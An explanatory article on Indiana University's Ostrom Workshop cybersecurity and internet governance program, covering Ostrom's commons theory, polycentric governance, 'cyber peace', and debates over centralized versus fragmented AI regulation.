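# Indiana University's Ostrom Workshop Program on Cybersecurity and Internet Governance and its work on AI

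## The program, its people and the Ostrom theory it uses

Scholars in the Program on Cybersecurity and Internet Governance at Indiana University Bloomington study how governments, companies and other groups make and enforce rules for the internet, computer security and artificial intelligence. The program is part of the Ostrom Workshop, a research institute that the political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom founded at the university in 1973. Elinor Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for her work on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation water. The Ostroms developed their theory from such cases and from studies of city services such as policing, and the program's scholars apply it to digital technology.

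### Origins and leadership

In August 2016 the Workshop had three research programs running or in preparation, according to *Ostrom Workshop*, a page of Indiana University's economics department. They covered natural resources; political, economic and legal institutions; and cybersecurity and the internet. In the Indiana Daily Student's *New Ostrom program assesses issues of cybersecurity* (2017), Scott Shackelford, a legal scholar at the university's Kelley School of Business, said that he and Lee Alston, the economist who then directed the Workshop, came up with the cybersecurity program together. They meant it to draw on the business, law and informatics schools. Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford Law School, keeps a copy of the article online, in which Shackelford describes his own method as "a bottoms-up approach to cybersecurity".

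Shackelford worked on Elinor Ostrom's subject well before he began directing a program at her institute. His curriculum vitae lists a 2012 Cambridge doctoral thesis on governing the global commons, a 2013 article on managing space weapons and orbital debris, and a 2015 award for junior scholars named after Ostrom. It dates his directorship from September 2016. Much of the job, as he describes it there, is recruiting affiliated faculty from Bloomington and Indianapolis, running monthly seminars, inviting visiting scholars and organizing occasional conferences. In the program's first year, speakers at its colloquium tried applying Ostrom's design principles to current cybersecurity questions, according to the institute's newsletter, Ostrom Workshop's *Polycentric Circles* (2017).

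Shackelford became acting director of the whole Workshop on August 1, 2019, and its executive director on December 1 of that year, while continuing to direct the program. Alston, who had led the Workshop for five years, returned to teaching. The university announced Shackelford's appointment only on February 3, 2020, the date in the Indiana Daily Student's *IU's Ostrom Workshop appoints new executive director*. On August 4, 2025, Shackelford started work as associate vice president and vice chancellor for research. The Ostrom Workshop announced the move a week later without naming a successor. An undated page of the political science department, Indiana University's *Scott Shackelford*, still lists him as the program's director, so he may have kept that post. It is unclear from the university's public pages who has directed the Workshop or the program since his move.

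### Neighboring bodies at the university

The Workshop now has seven research programs, which cover cybersecurity, commons governance, data, the environment and natural resources, food and farming, political economy, and outer space. The Program on Data Management and Information Governance is the closest in subject to Shackelford's. Angie Raymond, another professor of business law and ethics, directs it. It dates from November 2017, according to Ostrom Workshop's *Data Management & Information Governance*. It also deals with AI. In Ostrom Workshop's *Polycentric Circles* (2020), Raymond listed AI among the topics of the program's recent conferences on data governance.

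The two directors often work together. According to the Ostrom Workshop's page on the cybersecurity program, their programs jointly hosted a conference on smart cities in October 2018 and set up a shared working group on the governance of blockchains, the distributed ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Raymond is also one of Shackelford's four co-authors on *Should We Trust a Black Box to Safeguard Human Rights?* (2022), a comparative study of AI governance. Rachel Dockery was Shackelford's only co-author on *Governing AI* (2021).

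Two more bodies with similar names are outside the Workshop. The Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research has worked on security technology, education and policy since 2003, according to Spaces4Learning's *Indiana University to Help Secure Indiana’s 2020 Elections* (2019). Shackelford became its executive director only in July 2022, when it had a staff of twelve, so its earlier work was not done under him or the program. In January 2019, he and Raymond described the center as a partner they hoped to gain for one of their joint projects, in Ostrom Workshop's *Polycentric Circles* (2019). Whereas the program does research, the IU Cybersecurity Clinic trains governments, businesses, nonprofits and individuals to protect themselves. Shackelford founded the clinic and is its academic director, according to his profile on the university's cybersecurity site, *Scott Shackelford*.

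### The collective action problem

The Ostroms' theory starts from a conflict between what benefits one party and what benefits the group. Suppose that ten firms use the same software and could pay jointly for a service that finds flaws in it and warns all ten. Each share in the service costs $10,000 and helps it catch more flaws, which saves each of the ten firms $3,000 in losses, even those that have bought nothing. A share therefore saves the group $30,000 but saves the buyer only $3,000. The table shows one firm's net gain under two assumptions about the other nine.

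| The other nine firms | This firm pays | This firm does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| All pay | +$20,000 | +$27,000 |
| None pay | −$7,000 | $0 |

The firm is $7,000 better off keeping its money, whatever the others do. The same is true for each of the other nine. But if all ten keep their money, each forgoes a gain of $20,000. This is a collective action problem, in which each party gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed.

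The usual remedy is an authority that makes everyone pay. A fine of more than $7,000 for each firm that doesn't pay would be enough. But repeating the decision can also make paying worthwhile. Suppose the ten firms decide again every month, each can see who has paid, and all stop paying for good once anyone cheats. A cheat then collects $27,000 once and nothing afterwards. If *p* is the chance that the arrangement runs for another month, a firm that keeps paying can expect $20,000 / (1 − *p*) in total. That exceeds $27,000 whenever *p* is above 7/27, or about 26 percent. The firms can sustain the service without an outside authority, provided they expect to keep dealing with one another and can tell who cheated.

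Much depends on those two provisos, and meeting them takes effort. Somebody has to check who paid and enforce the penalty. Each firm would rather leave that task to the other nine, which creates a second collective action problem. Elinor Ostrom spent much of her fieldwork studying how real groups overcome it.

### Common-pool resources and the eight design principles

Her best-known cases involve common-pool resources, such as fisheries, where it is hard to keep people out and what one person takes is no longer there for anyone else. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that herders who share an open pasture will each keep adding animals until they ruin it. Many readers concluded that only private ownership or state control could save such resources.

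In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom gathered cases in which users had managed a shared resource themselves, some of them for centuries. Villagers in Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, had a rule from 1517 that no one could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. This tied each family's use to the size of its hay crop, and neighbors could check it by counting cows. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers had fought over the best spots. They agreed on a list of fishing sites and drew lots for starting positions each September. Each day every boat moved one site east, or one site west from January, so that all had a turn at the good sites. The fishers largely enforced the system themselves, because anyone who found another boat in his spot had good reason to object.

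Ostrom also studied failures, including other Turkish fisheries. Comparing the arrangements that had lasted with those that had collapsed, she drew out eight design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users must contribute is in proportion to what they receive.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
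4. The users, or monitors who answer to them, keep watch on the resource and on one another.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offenses.
6. Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
7. Outside governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, the users organize in layers, with small groups inside bigger ones.

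The principles describe a pattern across cases. Ostrom called them speculative when she published them and did not offer them as a recipe. Later evidence has mostly been favorable. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found the principles well supported, though they split three of them into finer parts. Those studies covered community management of natural resources, so the support does not automatically extend to other areas.

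### Polycentric governance

The eighth principle connects this work to an older idea of Vincent Ostrom's. In 1961 he, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren published an article on American metropolitan areas, where dozens of cities, counties and special districts provide overlapping services. Reformers regarded this as chaos and wanted to merge the units. The three argued that such an area could work as a system if its governments took one another into account by competing, signing contracts or bringing disputes to a common forum such as a court. They called this arrangement polycentric. In a polycentric arrangement, several partly independent authorities make and enforce rules on the same matter and adjust to one another, and none is in overall command.

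Elinor Ostrom tested the idea by studying police forces. Around 1970 she and her students compared three small independent departments near Indianapolis with the city's far larger one, in similar neighborhoods. Residents served by the small departments generally reported equal or better service. In later studies of many more metropolitan areas, she and her colleagues found that larger departments had no advantage in patrol work but did have one in crime laboratories and radio dispatch. The argument for polycentric governance is therefore that different tasks have different best sizes and a system with many centers can match the size to the task, rather than that small is always better. Much of the police evidence came from surveys of residents, who can judge how fast a patrol car arrives better than they can judge a laboratory's work.

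Having many authorities does not by itself produce good results. In *Polycentric Systems of Governance* (2019), Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby draw on the literature to identify conditions under which scholars expect the arrangement to work. The authorities should operate at several levels and use a variety of rules, so that one authority's mistake does not spread to the others. Their combined jurisdiction should match the extent of the problem. They also need some general rules in common, ways to learn from one another, mechanisms that hold each of them accountable, and ways to settle conflicts.

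The condition about reach is easy to underrate. Two states might set different security standards for internet-connected cameras. If both can see how many cameras attackers take over under each standard, the better one may spread, which would make the duplication worthwhile. But if a manufacturer can move to a third state with no standard and keep selling in the first two, the rules bind only those who choose to stay. Much of the dispute between supporters and critics of polycentric AI governance is about which of these situations AI resembles.

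### Which parts carry over to software and AI

Shackelford's program has to apply this theory to problems very different from managing pastures and policing. Whether the theory fits cyberspace was already an open question at the Workshop in October 2018, when Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave the Workshop's annual memorial lecture. According to Georgia Tech, Mueller doubted that national sovereignty was workable or desirable in cyberspace and examined whether global commons models apply instead.

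The first difficulty is that use does not deplete software. A thousand people can copy a program, or the numerical weights that make up an AI model, without degrading the original, so software has no direct counterpart to Hardin's overgrazed pasture. Likewise, the warning about a flaw in the example above loses nothing when ten firms read it instead of one. Some things around the software do run out, such as computing capacity and the time of volunteers who maintain free code. But the danger online is usually that too few people contribute to security and upkeep, not that too many use the product. Ostrom treated both dangers in her work on irrigation, where farmers must clean the canals as well as share the water. Her account of how groups get their members to contribute applies to software with little change, but her rules for rationing what people take mostly do not.

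People can be excluded from some AI models more easily than from others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a customer or close an account, but once a developer has published a model's weights for download, nobody can recall the copies. The first principle, clear boundaries, therefore has almost no meaning for published models, though it is clear how it applies to hosted ones.

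The community poses a harder problem. Törbel's families knew one another and expected their grandchildren to share the same meadow. Internet users number in the billions, many use invented names, and they come and go. In the example of the ten firms, cooperation held because a cheat collected $27,000 only once. A cheat who can return the next month under a new name collects it every time, so the threat to stop paying no longer deters cheating. Monitoring is also harder, because neighbors can count cows from the path, but a firm cannot easily see whether its suppliers have repaired their software or what a rival laboratory has trained its model to do. The fifth principle, small first penalties, makes sense where a first offense does little damage, as one extra cow does. A badly secured server can let attackers into a hundred other networks, so applying the principle there needs a separate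 argument.

The second principle, that rules should suit local conditions, is also harder to meet when those conditions change quickly. The Törbel rule suited its valley for centuries because the valley changed slowly, but a rule for a fast-moving technology can become unsuitable within a year or two of its adoption. In *Governing the Internet of Everything*, a chapter on connected devices, Shackelford observes that systems of governance have struggled to keep up with the rate of innovation.

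The theory can still apply online, because some digital communities resemble Ostrom's villages. One is REN-ISAC, a center at Indiana University through which universities and research networks exchange warnings about attacks. Its members are identifiable institutions with reputations, they expect to keep needing one another, and the center can exclude outsiders and members who leak information. Most of the eight principles apply almost as written to such a group, but far less readily to everyone who uses, copies or alters an AI model. Scholars who study shared information have developed a separate framework for such knowledge commons.

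Polycentric governance is easier to apply to the internet as a description than as a recommendation. The internet clearly has many centers of authority, since engineers' standards bodies, companies, national regulators and courts all make rules that affect the same traffic. Recommending this arrangement also requires showing that these bodies learn from one another, that someone can hold them to account, and that their combined reach matches the problem. Researchers in the police studies could test such claims by comparing similar neighborhoods served by different departments, but an attack that crosses forty countries in an hour doesn't allow that kind of comparison.

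## Cyber peace and the program's cybersecurity work

The program first argued for polycentric governance in cybersecurity. According to the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, Shackelford turned to the subject after studying global commons such as Antarctica and the deep seabed, because he saw similar collective action problems on the internet. He calls his goal cyber peace, a stable and secure internet that respects people's rights, not just an absence of attacks.

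### Negative and positive cyber peace

The term "cyber peace" predates the program. A 2008 meeting at the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Sciences led to the Erice Declaration, whose six principles include the free flow of information and the avoidance of cyber conflict. The distinction between negative and positive peace comes from Johan Galtung, a founder of peace studies. Negative peace is the absence of violence, while positive peace also requires just and lasting relations between people. In 1969 Galtung defined violence broadly, as whatever keeps people's lives worse than they could be. He argued that a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was probably unavoidable, but that the same death today counts as violence because medicine could prevent it. Shackelford, Douzet and Ankersen (2022) extend his reasoning to technology in their *Introduction* to the edited volume *Cyber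 Peace*, arguing that as the means of protecting people improve, the harm from failing to use them grows.

Negative cyber peace would mean an end to cyberattacks, which the Ostrom Workshop considers desirable but politically and technically unlikely, at least in the near term. The three editors define positive cyber peace as a polycentric system that respects human rights, spreads internet access along with good security practices, strengthens governance by bringing governments, companies and civil society together, and promotes stability and sustainable development.

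Shackelford (2014), in *Exploring the Meaning of “Cyber Peace”*, wanted to reduce conflict, crime and espionage online to levels comparable to other business and national security risks, so some attacks would continue even under cyber peace. He gave no figure for an acceptable level, and a bank and an army would probably choose very different ones.

### The argument for many centers

Shackelford (2013) made the polycentric argument when a growing number of governments wanted more state control of the internet. Two of his case studies were private bodies: ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose engineers write technical standards. Governments were divided. *On Climate Change and Cyber Attacks* (Shackelford, 2016) reports that only 89 of 193 member states signed the final resolution at a 2012 conference of the International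 Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

Shackelford therefore doubts that a single treaty could achieve cyber peace. Its drafters would first have to define a cyber weapon, which is hard because the same program can test a network's defenses or break through them. Inspectors would struggle to verify that a state had complied, because the equipment and skills are widespread and have innocent uses. Small groups of states can often agree sooner. He also fears that a single global body would crowd out good practices that companies and engineers develop.

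Companies are especially important because they run most of the systems at risk. Shackelford, Timothy Fort and Jamie Prenkert (2015), in *How Businesses Can Promote Cyber Peace*, put the private share of American critical infrastructure at more than 90 percent. They regard the private sector as a laboratory for security practices. Google, for instance, began to warn Gmail users when it suspected a government-backed attacker had targeted them, and Twitter, Facebook and Microsoft later introduced similar warnings. Camille François, who worked on such warnings, says in an interview in *Reflections and Research Notes*, the last part of the 2022 volume, that some users told her they had mistaken the warning for a routine notice, so even a widely adopted practice may not protect everyone it reaches.

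Agreements that include companies can also attract many signatures. France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018, and by early 2020 it had the support of 77 countries and more than 600 companies, though it binds none of them. Shackelford acknowledged the limits of voluntary action in his 2014 book, where he wrote that self-organization by local groups can fall short and that regulators should combine laws, norms, markets and computer code.

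### A payment fraud in an Indiana town

In business email compromise, a fraudster might pose as a town's paving contractor and email an Indiana town clerk new bank details for the next payment. *IOT Cybersecurity*, an Indiana Office of Technology presentation for local governments, lists this as the most common kind of fraud and its remedy as non-technical. The clerk can check the request by phoning the contractor on a number already in the town's files, which a distant authority cannot do for her.

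Other organizations can do things the town cannot. The town's email company may see the same message arriving at thousands of addresses and block it everywhere. Because email companies follow the same IETF authentication standards, the receiving server can check whether a message came from the domain in its address. That check does not catch a thief who has registered a similar-looking domain or taken over the contractor's real account. An insurer can compare losses across hundreds of towns and refuse to cover a payment if nobody confirmed the new details by phone, which gives the town a financial reason to make the call even though no law requires it.

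Governments can impose requirements and provide funding. State law requires the town to report an incident to the Indiana Office of Technology within two business days of discovering it. The office offers free training with simulated fraudulent emails, and it expected $20 million in federal money over four years for local cybersecurity. If the thief is abroad, the police may need a treaty such as the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which commits its members to outlaw such fraud and help one another obtain evidence. Shackelford counted 41 members in 2016, and they can opt out of some provisions. The police may be unable to pursue a thief in a country outside the convention, such as Russia.

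These layers reinforce one another only if information passes between them. If the clerk reports the fraud, the state can warn other towns and add the trick to its training. But if the clerk tells only the bank, the thief can send the same email to the next county. The state also offers free risk assessments based on published security frameworks. An insurer could use the results instead of devising its own test, and charge a well-defended town less. Shackelford acknowledges that a fragmented system without a clear hierarchy can produce gridlock and inconsistency. Here, the state, the email company and the insurer might each assume that another had warned other towns.

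### The three books

Shackelford's *Managing Cyber Attacks in International Law, Business, and Relations* (2014) first defines the threat and covers who controls cyberspace, then turns to technical vulnerabilities. It proposes reaching cyber peace gradually, with companies, engineers and governments settling limited problems one at a time until their agreements form a dense set of rules. In his 2014 essay, Shackelford suggested that, as first steps, the leading cyber powers could form a forum and agree on norms to protect the financial system, air traffic control and energy. Countries could also write security into trade and investment treaties, and companies or others could give away tools against malicious software.

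Shackelford and Kastelic (2016), in *Toward a State-Centric Cyber Peace*, analyzed 34 national cybersecurity strategies for trends in governance, at a time when many people expected governments to do more. In his article on climate change, Shackelford proposed borrowing from the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each country announces its own pledge and reports on its progress. The comparison is weakest on checking the pledges, because outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use but cannot easily tell how many secret software flaws its intelligence agencies are keeping for attacks.

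*Governing New Frontiers in the Information Age* (2020) compares cyberspace with other shared domains, including the deep seabed and the Moon. It considers private ownership, state control and common property before turning to polycentric governance. The 2022 volume, *Cyber Peace*, includes chapters by many other authors, some of whom disagree with Shackelford. In its chapter on AI, Tabrez Ebrahim warns of an arms race in AI for cyberattack and defense, and proposes an international service corps of AI specialists to offset the competition between states.

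### Doubts within the 2022 volume

Renée Marlin-Bennett finds the concept of cyber peace imprecise in the opening chapter of the volume's first part, *Beyond Stability, toward Cyber Peace*. She argues that the four features are different kinds of things, since one is a set of rights, another is the spread of a technology, and a third is a preferred form of governance. She also thinks that talk of peace can blur the difference between ending real violence and persuading people to use better passwords. She considers most online fraud a matter for law enforcement, because a society can be peaceful and still have crime. By that standard, the fraud against the Indiana town would have little to do with cyber peace, whereas Shackelford's definition includes it.

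Her point about causes is harder to answer. She cites the political scientist Paul Diehl's warning that definitions of positive peace often include the conditions meant to produce it. The editors' definition has this flaw because it defines cyber peace as a polycentric system. A country with secure networks, full respect for rights and a single strong regulator could not qualify. The definition thus excludes the centralized systems that researchers should compare with polycentric ones to test the theory. Leaving the form of governance out of the definition would avoid this problem and let researchers ask which form does best on the remaining features.

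Marlin-Bennett also questions whether collaboration among unequal parties deserves so much trust. At ICANN, she notes, industry has significantly more say than ordinary users.

Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen argue that cyber operations can offer a way out of a war, so fewer attacks may not always mean more peace. They used a case study and a survey experiment built around a war game to examine how leaders behave in a crisis. They argue that leaders tend to use cyber operations to send a signal or cause limited harm without raising tensions. However, a war game shows what players choose in an invented crisis, and a real adversary might not interpret an intrusion as restraint.

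In the chapter that closes the volume's third part, Frédérick Douzet, Aude Géry and François Delerue find that states negotiate over rules while protecting their own ability to attack. Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *From Cyber War to Cyber Peace*, likewise observe that more states are building offensive forces, and look for lessons in how governments contained earlier military technologies. This is a serious problem for a polycentric approach, because some of the most powerful centers benefit from flaws that the others are trying to repair. As a partial remedy, Rob Knake and Adam Shostack propose public monitoring tools, comparable to the seismographs that detect nuclear tests, so that people need not rely on spy agencies to learn who has broken an agreement.

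### Working groups, grants and training

The program's Cyber Peace Working Group grew out of the Cyber Peace Alliance, which the program built with nonprofit foundations. The Workshop also hosts a group on cyber public health, which Shostack leads with Yurie Ito. Its members want to study computer security as epidemiologists study disease, by comparing whole populations to learn which risk factors lead to harm and which precautions work. They hope a major university will have a laboratory for the subject by 2030. Their biggest obstacle is a shortage of data. The Ostrom Workshop says Florence Nightingale arguably had more relevant large-scale data than security professionals have now.

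CIRCUIT, another Workshop initiative, concerns catastrophic cyber risks to critical infrastructure, especially in finance. The Ostrom Workshop lists four research projects under it, on the division of duties between the public and private sectors, standard terms for insurance policies, the knowledge gap among small firms and consumers, and lessons from natural disasters, piracy, public health and political risk insurance. Standard terms matter because customers cannot easily compare policies or know what they have bought if each insurer defines a catastrophe differently.

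The training projects involve other parts of the university. In October 2023, Google's philanthropic arm awarded the IU Cybersecurity Clinic $500,000 to add undergraduates to its roughly 40 graduate students. The clinic is separate from the program, but the Workshop was its administrative home at the time, according to the Ostrom Workshop. The clinic's clients included the Bloomington Fire Department and policymakers in Kosovo and Ghana.

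The Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research and Purdue University run Indiana's local-government risk assessments. The state announced them in October 2022 and promised at least 342 over four years, as StateScoop reported in *Indiana, state universities to provide local governments cyber assessments*. Inside INdiana Business' *State teams with Purdue, IU for local government cybersecurity program* put the state's funding at $3.96 million, or about $11,600 for each of the 342. Local officials fill out a questionnaire, and then someone from one of the universities visits. In December 2024 the state extended the service to water and wastewater plants, according to Wastewater Digest's *Indiana expands cybersecurity assessments to water, wastewater facilities* (2024). 953wiki reported in *IOT & IDEM Expand Cybersecurity Assessment Program with Purdue and IU* that the universities had completed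 nearly 100 assessments by then, which was less than a third of the target after about half the time.

In 2023 the Workshop, the Kelley School and the center began work with the United States Military Academy at West Point on a library of training material for base commanders, local leaders and first responders. The Department of Defense provided $506,000, according to Indiana University's *West Point collaboration with IU brings new library of military and cybersecurity* (2023). The partners planned for a clinic class to help assess the material in spring 2024. Their evaluation was to include awareness of real incidents and coordination between commanders and civilians.

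The state and the universities have announced funding, student numbers and completed assessments for these projects, but those figures do not show whether anyone suffered fewer attacks.

### Whether many centers reduce attacks

Shackelford's work shows that many bodies already govern cybersecurity, but not that this arrangement reduces attacks. He acknowledged in his 2016 article that comparisons of such complex systems can at best reveal correlations. He concluded that the existing rules were better than none, which is a low bar because the main alternative to polycentric governance is a more centralized system, not anarchy.

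His evidence from the internet's record was mixed. He found that cyber terrorism was rare, that there had been no genuine cyber war, and that the internet's basic protocols had kept working as the network grew. But he also cited annual losses of more than $400 billion from cybercrime and espionage. The protocols' success is weak evidence about security, because a company that ignored them would cut itself off from everyone else, while one that neglects security can often leave others to bear part of the cost.

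Shackelford also partly blamed "our fractured system of governance" for insecurity, though the polycentric system he proposes as a remedy also involves fragmentation. He could reply that members of a polycentric system adjust to one another, while those of a merely fractured system do not, but researchers would then need to measure that adjustment.

Anne Boustead and Shackelford explain in *Reflections and Research Notes* why such measurement is hard. Companies seldom disclose how they make security decisions. After a well-known breach, a government might require staff training while firms quietly improve their equipment. If breaches then fell, a researcher who could see only the new law might wrongly credit the training. Many victims also do not keep records. An older national survey, reported in the State of Indiana's *Local Government Guide 1.0*, found that 54 percent of local governments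 did not catalog or count attacks.

Indiana has some of what a better test would need, because its local governments must report incidents and the universities are assessing them over several years. Researchers would have to randomize the order of visits, since places that volunteer early may already be more careful than the rest. Even then, there would be few incidents to compare. If 342 local governments were assessed, another 342 were not, and 5 percent of the unassessed group had a serious incident in a year, that group would have about 17 incidents. If assessments prevented 30 percent of incidents, the assessed group would have about 12, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Assessed governments might also notice intrusions they would once have missed, which would raise their incident count even as their defenses improved.

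A trial like this would test the assessments, not polycentric governance. To test polycentric governance, researchers would have to compare states that provide a service through a single agency with states that provide the same service through several independent bodies.

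## The case for many centers of AI governance, and its critics

In *Governing AI* (2019), Shackelford and Rachel Dockery of Indiana University's law school extended the polycentric argument to AI. They observed that state, national and international regulators were considering rules for AI but had little idea how their efforts could reinforce one another. They called for new forms of nested governance, particularly among the United States, the European Union and China, and looked to research on polycentric systems for lessons. Law students who use H2O's online casebook *AI and the Law* read three sections of the article as an overview of corporate and international AI governance.

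### Nested rules and driverless cars

Nesting comes from the last of Elinor Ostrom's design principles. A small body governs what it can handle alone, and a larger one deals with problems that cross the smaller body's borders. Shackelford and Dockery give special attention to autonomous vehicles, which suit the idea well. In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles and the states license drivers. Software that drives a car is part of the vehicle but also does the driver's job, so both levels have a claim to regulate it.

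A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how the levels can work together. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian, and a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, then struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days and recalled 950 cars in November. The federal regulator later fined it $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. California's decision thus protected people in other states, but only because the state controlled access to roads that Cruise needed.

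Such cases have not yet led to general rules. *Future of AI is in the states*, a study of state policies on autonomous vehicles, notes that governments and scholars still lack a common framework for governing AI.

Nesting is harder among the United States, the European Union and China, the three powers that Shackelford and Dockery single out. California belongs to a federal system whose courts can settle its conflicts with Washington, but no comparable body stands above these three, so their rules can coexist without being nested in a larger system. The three could still exchange accident reports or recognize one another's safety tests, but each could stop at any time.

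Shackelford's public statements on AI regulation from 2023 to 2026 are hard to find, so it is unclear what he thinks of the main AI laws passed since the article appeared, or whether he would want Congress to override state AI laws.

### What a central body could do better

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and negotiations moved to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other treaties and international bodies to ask whether AI needs a central institution. They treat centralization as a matter of degree. The World Trade Organization governs most world trade, for instance, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

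A central body can have more political power. The WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Without such a body, treaties can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to amend it to fix the problem.

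The best reply comes from Cihon and colleagues, who point out that the WTO had the express support of the United States, so its strength may simply reflect power its backers already had. States with a technological lead have mostly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare. A new AI organization would face the same opposition.

Taking part in a single body is also cheaper. If ten organizations each hold meetings on AI, a small country or a charity must pay for ten trips and find experts for every meeting, while a large company can easily afford to attend. But a central body gives lobbyists a single target. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Neither arrangement protects weaker parties by itself, and paying for them to attend would help under both.

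Having many centers also makes it easier to forum shop, or choose the body most likely to give the desired result. When poorer countries raised intellectual property at the UN's trade and development conference, rich countries resisted discussing it there and moved the issue first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO. Campaigners can also use forum shopping to get around a deadlock, as opponents of landmines did when they left a stalled forum and obtained the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the weapons. Overall, forum shopping seems to favor the powerful, since the United States led most of the successful cases.

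### Where a central body does worse

Central institutions take a long time to build. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for three years and waited another eight for it to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. Talks tend to be especially slow when a few states have much more at stake in a technology than others, or when companies know more about it than governments, and both are true of AI.

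Treaties also face a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement so that the American president could join without the Senate's consent, and the weaker terms applied to every other member too. Separate agreements might avoid this. For military AI, states could sign one treaty on testing standards, another on liability and a third on limits to use, and a major power that rejected one might accept the others.

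A central body may be brittle once it exists. It may fail to adapt, and a public failure could discredit later and better proposals. A system of many bodies collapses only if all of them fail at once, but adding bodies makes that less likely only if they have separate sources of information. Suppose that four regulators each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault in an AI system. If they run independent tests, the chance that all four miss it is 0.2⁴, or one in 625. If they all rely on the same report from the developer, and the report has a 20 percent chance of omitting the fault, the chance that all four miss it is still one in five.

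A central body could make itself less brittle through rules that expire unless members renew them, or through regular renegotiation. Cihon and colleagues conclude that an institution's design matters a great deal, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. In the meantime, they recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, take steps to cooperate, and fill gaps in their coverage. Researchers could survey officials, map the links between organizations and compare their documents by computer. These studies would supply some of the evidence of mutual adjustment missing from Shackelford's work on cybersecurity.

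### Coordination and the other limits McGinnis finds

Some of the most useful criticism comes from within the Workshop. Michael McGinnis, a political scientist and former director, identified six common failures of polycentric governance. In *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice* (2016), he calls coordination failures the "Achilles' heel" of polycentric governance. Coordination is a collective action problem because it benefits even the authorities that do nothing to achieve it. The 1961 article that introduced polycentric governance mentioned coordination almost in passing, and McGinnis thinks this led later readers to assume that order would emerge spontaneously.

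Supporters can point to trade, where many regional and sectoral agreements eventually came together in the WTO. But Cihon and colleagues note that this took decades. In AI, a few countries and companies also hold most of the computing power and expertise, so they have less need to compromise than the members of a more equal group.

Polycentric systems also tend to change in small steps, because many parties can block a large reform. McGinnis uses American health care as an example. Many early supporters of Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, hoped it would grow to cover everyone. But the program cost far more than expected, which created strong opposition to expansion, and people who already had coverage were reluctant to risk losing it. An early AI law could have a similar effect if companies that had paid to comply with it resisted a better one.

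Three more of the failures he describes concern complexity and unequal power. People may no longer understand a system with so many parts, or know which official to blame when something goes wrong. Authorities may coordinate within one field, such as health, but seldom across fields, which matters for AI because the same model can serve hospitals, banks and armies. Small groups with a strong common interest organize more easily than large, scattered ones, which in AI favors a few developers over the many people who use their products.

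The sixth failure is a lack of moral clarity, since groups can cooperate to exploit others, and a system that makes cooperation easier helps them too.

McGinnis nonetheless supports polycentric governance. He recommends looking for "missing institutions", much as economists look for missing markets, and making organizing easier for groups that find it hard. A company that dominates its market might still face a challenge in the courts or from elected officials. In an earlier paper, *Costs and Challenges of Polycentric Governance* (2011), he argued that institutions built from the bottom up enjoy more legitimacy and suit local conditions better.

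These are reasonable replies, but the idea of missing institutions makes the theory hard to test. If people can always blame a failure on an institution that nobody has built yet, no failure will count against polycentric governance. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to specify in advance which institutions a system needs and what results they should produce.

### The dispute over American state laws

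The same disagreement divides Americans over whether states should regulate AI. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* puts the number passed at more than 180. The totals depend on what counts as an AI law. Curl and Rozenshtein object that the label lumps together deepfakes, biased decision-making systems and rogue AI.

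Opponents say that dozens of different codes will slow the industry down. R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, also argues that AI involves interstate commerce and speech far more than older technologies did, so many state laws will conflict with the Constitution. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, its scholar Adam Thierer warned Congress that state rules could be costlier and more confusing than Europe's. *The high price of regulating AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, calls fragmented regulation a tax on experimentation.

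The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues more specifically, on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment, that one state's rules about training AI would change the model that the whole country uses. A farmer can build different pens for pigs whose meat will go to California, but an AI company cannot afford to train a separate leading model for the state, because each training run takes months and the second model could cost a billion dollars.

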